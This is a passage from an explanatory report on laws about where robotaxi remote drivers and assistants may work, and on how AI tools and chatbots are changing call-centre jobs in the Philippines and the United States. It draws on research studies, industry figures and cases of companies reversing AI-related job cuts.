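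### Rules for remote drivers and remote assistants

The rules for vehicles are much stricter about remote driving than about remote assistance:

| Rule | Status | Remote driving | Remote assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, 2019 | In force | Worker must be in the US with a US licence | Unclear |
| California, SB 1246 | Signed, applies from July 2028 | Worker must be in the US with a licence valid in California | No location rule |
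| US House transport bill, for trucks and buses | Announced in May 2026 | Worker must be in the US or a US territory | Same |
| Law Commission of England and Wales, 2023 | Advice to the government | Ban on driving from abroad | Not covered |
| Germany, 2021 | In force | Separate rules | Technical qualification |

In Florida, a remote human operator must be physically in the United States and hold an American driving licence, according to the Florida Senate's analysis of the bill. The requirement follows a provision that lets a car run with nobody in it while a "teleoperation system" is engaged, so it applies to somebody who drives the car remotely. It is less clear whether it covers somebody who only provides guidance when the car's software requests help. Waymo was carrying passengers in Miami in early 2026, when half its assistants were in the Philippines. Either it took the rule to cover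 only remote drivers, or it sent requests from Florida to its American centres.

An earlier draft of California's SB 1246 would have required anybody who advises, supervises or controls a commercial driverless vehicle to be in the United States and hold a California licence, according to a California Assembly analysis. The governor signed the final version on 30 September 2026. According to its official digest, which GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces, the location and licence rule applies only to remote drivers. Waymo says it has no remote drivers, so on that reading it would not have to move anybody. Tesla's assistants can drive a car slowly as a last resort, but the company already employs them in Texas and California.

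The act's opening findings still state that people who give cars "remote input" must be in the country, because distance adds delay. The narrower rule therefore looks like a political compromise. It also makes the definition of a driver more important. If a court accepted Koopman's argument that supplying a single input can make somebody a driver, Waymo's Philippine centres could no longer help cars in California.

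SB 1246 may do more for employment through its staffing rules. A developer must have enough remote staff to respond immediately whenever a car requests support, unless the mobile network has failed. In the earlier example of 3,000 cars, almost eliminating waits takes 14 more people on duty, all of whom could be in Manila. Developers must also send a local technician immediately after a crash or when a 911 centre asks for one, and those jobs have to be in California. Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, cited the technician requirement when arguing for the bill on behalf of California's cities. Under the previous law, developers did not have to send anyone, and police or fire crews could be left to deal with a stalled car.

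A minimum ratio of workers to vehicles would have changed far more. GovBuddy's summary, apparently based on an earlier draft, describes a requirement for at least one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles. A fleet of 3,000 cars would need 1,000 people on duty, whereas Waymo has about 70. The official digest includes no such ratio.

The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* criticises the bill for prescribing how developers must operate instead of setting a performance standard. It also argues that the bill contradicts rules the state's vehicle department had spent two years preparing. The first objection has some force against a location rule, which doesn't regulate whether an assistant's answers are right. It is weaker against the duty to respond immediately, which is close to a performance standard.

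The strictest proposal concerns trucks. In May 2026, House lawmakers announced a transport bill that would require remote assistants, remote drivers and dispatchers of automated commercial vehicles to be in the United States or a US territory, such as Puerto Rico, according to Hoodline (2026). The bill would also override state safety rules for these vehicles, a change the industry has long wanted, according to Jacobin's *Congress Is Trying to Preempt State Robotruck Regulations* (2026). Accepting the location requirement in return could require little change from truck developers. Aurora's assistants are all in the United States, and its competitor Bot Auto has promised to keep its own there too, according to FreightWaves' *Bot Auto commits to U.S.-based remote assistance operators*.

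Senator Markey has promised a bill that would set standards for assistants' location, qualifications and connection delay, and would require companies to report on the assistants' work. He had apparently not introduced it by early December 2026, so no federal law yet specifies where Waymo's assistants must work.

In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales, an independent body that advises on law reform, recommended a ban on remotely driving vehicles in Britain from overseas. Its reason was that the police could not easily investigate or prosecute a driver in another country. It left open lifting the ban if governments agreed on enforcement.

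Germany regulates who does the work more closely. Its 2021 law on driverless vehicles requires a "technical supervisor" who can switch a vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. This is remote assistance work. Under a later ordinance, the supervisor must have a driving licence and a qualification in engineering or a related technical trade. TaskUs requires neither a degree nor technical training from its American recruits, so a developer could not simply hire customer service staff for the German job. But India and the Philippines have plenty of engineers, and a requirement that excludes call-centre agents would make cheaper foreign engineers more attractive.

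### Why vehicles met these rules sooner

A remote driver working overseas can injure or kill someone, a far greater risk than a call-centre agent poses, and this largely explains why legislators acted early on vehicles. The small number of jobs involved probably made it easier. Florida's rule threatened no existing industry, whereas the Philippine and Indian call-centre industries had more than a million jobs to defend when the FCC made its proposal. The Star's *US plans to curb the call centre industry* (2026) describes how they prepared to fight it.

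A location rule would also cost developers little. At Goodall's prices, moving Waymo's roughly 35 Philippine posts to the United States would cost about $4 million a year, or $1,400 per car in a fleet of 3,000. Few people would gain much from repealing the rules, so they could last.

### The case for and against keeping the work at home

Delay is a strong safety argument for requiring remote drivers to work in the country. Waymo's connection to the Philippines is about a tenth of a second slower each way than its domestic one, and a car at 30 miles per hour travels 1.3 metres in that time. A remote driver there would see the road late, and their steering would reach the car late. A robotaxi that has stopped for guidance about a row of cones, however, loses nothing by waiting another tenth of a second. California's findings give delay as the reason for keeping both remote drivers and the workers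 who provide such guidance in the country, but it justifies restricting only the drivers.

Accountability also matters more for remote driving than for remote assistance. A remote driver who kills a pedestrian may face prosecution, which is hard to arrange if the driver is abroad. With remote assistance, the developer operates the car and has offices, permits and money in the country where it runs. A regulator can therefore fine the company or suspend its permit wherever the assistant works, but only if the law makes the company answerable for its assistants' mistakes.

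Security is the best argument for restricting where remote assistance is done. A foreign government might be able to demand the live video that assistants watch. In the AT&T case, staff abroad sold customers' data, but the case does not show that they do so more often than domestic staff. A developer could reduce the risk by limiting what assistants can record or look up, which would also protect passengers from dishonest domestic staff.

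Licence rules are relevant because an assistant who has never learned American road law may misread a junction, but they are crude. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Motional employs a few assistants who cannot get a licence because of a physical disability. A strict rule would exclude them from a job that involves no physical driving. A test on the rules of the road would check the same knowledge without excluding them.

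Developers, however, would lose cheap labour and convenient night cover. When it is three in the morning in Phoenix, it is six in the evening in Manila, so a Philippine assistant can be alert when an American one is struggling to stay awake. Aurora covers nights from within the United States with 12-hour shifts. This shows that a company can manage without foreign staff, but it doesn't show that tired people do the work equally well.

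One stated aim of SB 1246 is to protect transport workers, but there are far too few supervision jobs to make up for the driving jobs lost. A location rule would mainly benefit the few hundred Americans who got the supervision jobs.

### What licensing did in other occupations

Older professions offer some evidence on whether such rules work. Criscuolo and Garicano (2010), in *Offshoring and Wage Inequality*, compared British occupations that require a licence with others that do not, reasoning that a licence makes work harder to send abroad. As companies imported more services, pay in the licensed occupations rose relative to the rest. This fits the idea that licences protect workers from foreign competition and may even let them benefit from cheaper services.

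Remote supervisors are unlikely to see the same gain. Lawyers and doctors spend years qualifying, which keeps their numbers down. Most American adults already have a driving licence, so requiring one would keep foreigners out without making eligible workers scarce.

Radiology is a closer comparison, because a hospital can send a scan to India in seconds. Levy and Goelman (2005) found in *Offshoring and Radiology* that very little of the work had gone there, although American newspapers in the early 2000s had predicted that much of it would. A doctor who reads scans for an American hospital needs a licence from the state where the patient is, the hospital's approval and malpractice insurance. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, does not pay for readings from outside the country.

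Some scans did go abroad, mostly at night. Radiologists with American licences moved to places such as Sydney, where they could read overnight emergency scans during the day. They sent back preliminary reports, and a radiologist in the United States issued the final one in the morning. Licensing therefore restricted who could do the work, but it took the payment rule and the hospitals' own procedures to keep most of it in the country.

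A driving licence would be a much lower barrier than a medical licence. Suppose it cost $3,000 to fly a Philippine recruit to the United States to take the test. At a saving of $13.50 an hour, the employer would recover the money in less than six weeks of full-time work. Visa and residence requirements might be obstacles, but a legislature that wants the jobs to stay at home has to require this explicitly, as Florida did for remote operators.

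Radiology also suggests that, under a partial rule, assistants in Manila could handle overnight requests and pass anything serious to a licensed person in the United States, much as Waymo already does with crashes.

### Supervision jobs without a location rule

These vehicle rules all apply to public roads, so none would cover the workers in Manila who rescue robots in Tokyo shops. A shop robot moves slowly in a small space, and its operator's mistakes usually do little harm. Legislators have therefore had little reason to regulate the work, though that could change if a robot injured a customer. Much the same is true of warehouse robots, so developers can put the operators wherever wages are low and the connection is good enough.

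The supervision of office software is also mostly free of these limits. A person in India may check an American company's invoices after a program has processed them, subject to the ordinary rules on data. Customer service is the exception, because the rules for call centres could also cover the new jobs. If a chatbot for an American telephone company passes a caller to a worker in Manila, the FCC's cap could apply because the call is being answered abroad. The FCC is also asking whether to extend its rules to online chat and email. Under the Keep Call Centers in America bill, a caller who asked the AI for a human would have to get one in the United States. Jobs taking over calls from chatbots could therefore be harder to move abroad than jobs helping robotaxis remotely.

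## Artificial intelligence inside call centres: experiments and employment figures

Some call centres now use AI to suggest replies to staff during calls and chats, while others let a chatbot answer customers and pass on the cases it cannot resolve. Call centres are therefore an early test of whether people who lose routine work to software go on to supervise that software.

### Suggested replies for 5,172 agents

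The most detailed evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 support agents for an American company that sells software to small businesses. The agents solved customers' technical problems by text chat. Of these, 89% worked outside the United States, mostly in the Philippines, and some worked for subcontractors. The study examined an AI tool that suggested replies and links to technical documents. Only the agent saw the suggestions, and could send, edit or ignore them. The tool used an early GPT model from OpenAI, further trained on the company's past chats, with the best agents' chats marked as examples to follow.

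The company introduced the tool mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Two trainers ran all the training sessions and the budget limited the number of licences, so agents on the same team started in different months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each agent's output with the change over the same months among agents without the tool, allowing for experience. If an agent went from 2.0 to 2.5 solved problems an hour while similar colleagues without the tool went from 2.0 to 2.2, the estimated effect would be 0.3. These are the actual results:

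| | Average before | Change with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Length of a chat | 43 minutes | −3.7 minutes |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 (15%) |
| Share of chats solved | 82% | +1.3 points (could be chance) |
| Customer satisfaction score | 80 | −0.1 |

Managers decided which agents started using the tool first, which could have distorted the comparison. But a small pilot had already given the tool to 22 randomly chosen agents, and they improved by similar amounts. The records did not show who was in the pilot's control group, so these agents were compared with colleagues who did not yet have the tool.

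With the tool, the least skilled fifth of agents solved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth solved no more than before and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no tool. This is probably because the suggestions passed on the best agents' methods, which those agents already knew. When the software broke down, agents were still more productive than before they had it, so they had learned something from it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found signs that AI can disrupt the work of top agents.

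Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on pay or on how many people the company hired afterwards. The tool they studied came into use about two years before ChatGPT. Companies can now let a chatbot conduct a whole conversation, a different use of AI with different effects on jobs.

### Assisting an agent and supervising a chatbot

In the study, agents decided what to send every time and followed only 38% of the suggestions on average. When a chatbot works alone, its replies go straight to the customer, and a person sees only the cases it passes on or a sample of finished chats. That person has to take over a conversation that may already have gone wrong, or spot a mistake in one that looks normal. Workers who are good at answering customers are not necessarily good at this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 experiments in which people and AI working together did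 worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

The two uses of AI also affect staffing differently. Suppose customers start 1,000 chats an hour and each agent can finish two an hour, so the centre needs 500 agents. If AI suggestions raise each agent's output by 15%, it needs 435. If a chatbot instead finishes half the chats alone, the centre needs 250 agents for the rest, or 375 if those chats are harder and take 50% longer.

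Checking one in 20 of the chatbot's 500 chats an hour, at five minutes each, would take about two people. Checking every chat for one minute would take about eight. The chatbot has therefore removed at least 125 jobs and created between two and eight jobs reviewing its chats. Far more people handle the cases it passes on, but they are mostly doing their old job without the easy chats.

Agents left with only the hard chats could also be paid less. Managers at the software company estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40% of a typical agent's take-home pay. Agents usually earned these bonuses by handling more chats per hour and solving a high share of them. With only hard chats, they would miss both targets more often unless the employer changed the targets.

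### Jobs in the Philippines

Philippine call centres have kept growing since chatbots improved. According to *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (Quiambao, 2026), employment in contact centres and related services rose from 1.62 million in 2024 to 1.68 million in 2025. The trade association that supplied the figures expects 1.73 million in 2026. The country's outsourcing industry as a whole employed about 1.9 million people in 2025.

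The industry has become less optimistic about the next few years. In July 2026 its main association, IBPAP (2026), replaced its target for 2028 with a range. The table combines its figures with those in Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026) and Zapanta, in *Philippine BPOs slash growth goals on AI shift*, and adds the revenue per job:

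| | Revenue | Jobs | Revenue per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $40.3 billion | 1.89 million | $21,300 |
| 2028, target set in 2022 | $59 billion | 2.5 million | $23,600 |
| 2028, new best case | $50.5 billion | 2.14 million | $23,600 |
| 2028, new worst case | $43.3 billion | 1.85 million | $23,400 |

In the worst case, revenue rises by 7% over three years while 40,000 jobs disappear. According to BusinessWorld's *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (2026), the association blamed AI and competition from other countries.

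The new best case cuts both revenue and jobs by 14%, so revenue per job stays at the level the association expected in 2022. If firms could use AI to do the same work with fewer people at the same prices, revenue per job would be higher. The association seems instead to expect clients to send less work or pay less for it. AI could still be the cause, because an American company might use a chatbot to answer calls it would once have sent to Manila, or demand a share of its supplier's savings from AI. Foreign competitors and American limits on offshore calls could have the same effect.

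J. C. Punongbayan, an economist at the University of the Philippines, suggests a simpler explanation in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), which is that part of the cut may just correct a target that was too ambitious. Reaching 2.5 million jobs would have required growth of about 9.6% a year from 2025, while reaching 2.14 million requires about 4%, close to the actual rate in 2025.

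### Slok's argument and the replies

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argues that AI has not displaced offshore workers. If AI were replacing office workers on a large scale, Slok (2026) wrote, the losses should appear first in the Philippines and India. But unemployment has fallen in both countries since 2021, to about 5% in the Philippines and about 6% in India. According to *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026), he also says Philippine call-centre employment nearly doubled to 2 million between 2016 and 2025, though that total appears to be for the whole outsourcing industry.

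Slok attributes the growth to the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal, because people used steam power for more purposes once it became cheaper. Slok argues that AI similarly makes customer service cheaper, so companies buy more of it.

Slok is right that no collapse had happened by mid-2026, but national unemployment is a poor measure of job losses among call-centre workers. The Philippine workforce numbers roughly 50 million, and outsourcing employs about 4% of it. If a tenth of outsourcing workers lost their jobs and none found another, unemployment would rise by only about 0.4 percentage points. The rates Slok quotes also start in 2021, when the pandemic had made unemployment unusually high.

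The job totals cannot show what would have happened without AI. Punongbayan points out that firms can cut some jobs while adding others, and that hiring might have been stronger without AI. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that employment in the industry grew by 8.2% in 2023. At that rate, the industry would have added about 150,000 jobs in 2025. It added about 80,000, according to BusinessWorld's *IT-BPM industry still bullish on growth*. AI may explain some of the difference, but so may weaker demand or clients' worries about American restrictions.

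Some job losses may also be missing from the totals. Philippine employers can put workers on "floating status", suspending their work for up to six months without dismissing them. Ammachchi reports allegations that the American subcontractor TTEC did this to at least 1,500 call-centre employees. Former employees blamed the loss of a client's contract, so AI may not have been the cause.

Ammachchi also stresses that revenue is growing faster than employment, with 2026 forecasts of 5.3% for revenue and 3.6% for jobs, and attributes this partly to automation. The gap is weak evidence of automation because the revenue figures include price rises. If suppliers charge 3% more for the same hour of work, revenue grows 3% faster than employment without any automation. The slowdown in hiring is a better reason for concern.

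The Jevons argument also depends on how much extra service companies buy. When each agent solves 15% more problems, employment stays the same only if customers bring agents 15% more problems. Slok gives no figures on the number of calls or chats. Even if demand grew that much, a chatbot working alone could handle the extra conversations.

AI might also be moving jobs between countries. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Rogelberg that better language technology makes it easier to trade labour across borders. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the chat tool improved agents' English, especially among agents abroad. If AI makes Filipino agents easier for Americans to understand, it could increase employment in Manila while reducing it in the United States, where the number of customer service representatives has been falling. Nobody has measured how much of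 the Philippine growth comes from this effect.

### Young workers in American payroll records

Unlike the Philippine totals, American payroll records allow comparisons between occupations. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of each occupation's tasks a language model could help with.

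Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The gap came from weaker hiring, not from more people leaving or losing their jobs. Call centres can shrink in the same way. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it as an aid. The first use resembles a chatbot that works alone, and the second a tool that suggests replies.

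The 19% figure covers many occupations, from software developers to clerks, so it is not an estimate for call centres. It may also overstate AI's effect. When Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed groups fell from 18 to 9 percentage points. Exposed occupations had also grown unusually fast early in the pandemic and then lost ground before ChatGPT appeared. By 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll records but only about 2 in a large government survey, small enough to be due to chance. The researchers describe their findings as early indicators, not as proof that AI caused the fall.

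In occupations with few graduates, the gap extended to workers up to the age of 30, which suggests that a few years' experience may protect people less in those jobs. This is especially relevant to American call centres, whose jobs usually require no degree.

### Support jobs cut and restored

Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot. According to ITPro, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Information Age reports that the bank reversed the decision within weeks under pressure from the Finance Sector Union. The bank told the Cootamundra Herald that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and apologised to the staff.

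Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week did not support cutting 45 jobs. An agent in a typical in-house centre in the international survey took 65 calls a day, or 325 in a five-day week, so 2,000 calls are the work of about six people. Bank calls may take longer than average, but they would have to take about seven times as long to fill 45 jobs.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, relied on a chatbot to cut costs but began recruiting human support staff again in 2025. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that this reliance had gone too far, according to KSL's *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*. Salesforce eliminated 4,000 support jobs, and the remaining 5,000 workers share their roles with AI, according to Fortune (2026). Salesforce sells AI for customer service, so its chief executive, Marc Benioff, has a commercial reason to credit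 the software.

KSL notes that it is unknown how common these reversals are, and that companies don't always announce them, just as they avoided publicising the return of work from India. Gartner (2025), a research company that sells advice to customer service managers, surveyed 321 of them in October 2025 and found that only 20% had cut agents because of AI. Another 55% had stable staffing while serving more customers. In a later release about a survey of the same size, Gartner (2026) reports that 31% had made or planned layoffs because of AI by early 2027, and that 63% were reducing staff gradually by not replacing people who left.

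Workers may not get the same jobs back. Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2027, half of the companies that blamed AI for staff cuts will rehire people for similar work under different job titles. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports that Forrester, which also produced the best-known offshoring forecast of 2002, expects companies to reverse half of their AI layoffs, but by hiring offshore or at lower pay. If so, an American support job given to a chatbot could move to the Philippines if the chatbot fails. Gartner and Forrester both sell advice on the subject, and neither forecast includes a number of jobs.

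### Jobs overseeing AI

Some call-centre workers already supervise AI. They review its conversations, take over those it cannot finish, and correct the instructions or documents that led it to a wrong answer. There is little survey data on how many people do this. Gartner found that 42% of organisations were hiring for specialised AI roles, such as strategists, chatbot designers and automation analysts, but that figure does not measure how many workers hold these roles.

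Gartner also reports that 75% of managers were moving agents into new roles and 85% were adding tasks to agents' existing jobs. Neither figure separates supervising AI from other work, such as sales. Philippine industry leaders say AI is creating new kinds of job, and Tim Mobley, who runs the outsourcing company Connext Global, told Ammachchi that it changes jobs instead of eliminating them. All of them have an interest in reassuring workers and clients, and they did not say how many new jobs there were.

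Suppose, extending the earlier example, that chatbots took over half the work of the 1.68 million people in Philippine contact centres and reviewers checked one conversation in 20. Reviewing would then employ roughly 7,000 people, while between 420,000 and 840,000 jobs would disappear unless demand grew. The reviewing figure depends on invented review times, but even if reviewers spent a minute on every conversation, the work would employ fewer than 30,000 people.

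None of these surveys reports pay for the new roles. A chatbot designer probably earns more than an agent, but an agent who spends part of the day reviewing chats may stay on the same pay scale, much as robot operators in Manila earn about what call-centre agents do. In the American payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found almost no difference in base pay growth between more and less exposed occupations. This suggests that if workers in exposed jobs were taking on valuable supervisory duties, their employers were not generally rewarding them through base pay, though the data exclude bonuses.

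The new jobs probably go to experienced people. Reviewers need to know what a good answer looks like, and chatbots hand over the cases that second-tier technicians used to get. The payroll records fit this, since employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster in occupations where people mostly use AI as an aid, but they do not show who moved into which role.

### How beginners learn without the simple tasks

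Beginners in call centres usually learned on simple problems, such as a forgotten password, before moving on to harder ones. At the software company, new agents without the AI tool started at about 1.8 solved problems an hour and took eight to ten months to reach 2.5, while those with it took two months. The tool's suggested replies helped beginners most. A chatbot that works alone hurts beginners if it takes away the simple problems, because employers then have less reason to hire them and less useful work to give them.

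A call centre that automates its simple cases still has to replace the experienced agents who leave. Suppose a centre has 500 beginners on simple cases and 500 experienced agents on hard ones, and a third of the experienced agents leave each year. It can promote 167 beginners to replace them. If a chatbot takes over all the simple cases, the centre still needs 167 new experienced agents a year but has no beginners to promote. If each recruit needs six months of paid training, about 84 trainees will be on the payroll at any time, adding 17% to the remaining staff. The centre could instead hire experienced agents from competitors, but only while someone else is training them.

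The same shortage could eventually affect the AI. The chat tool learned from the company's best agents, and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond warn that it may get worse at solving new problems if those agents contribute fewer answers of their own. If a centre stopped training people, the tool would have fewer such agents to learn from.

Punongbayan wants employers to provide paid apprenticeships in which trainees move on to harder work under supervision. Recorded calls could help, because trainees can practise on thousands of real conversations without risk to a customer. Robotaxi developers have similar recordings of their cars' requests for help. If software learns to deal with traffic cones and closed lanes, the developers may need these recordings for training, because new remote assistants would then have to start with the difficult cases.
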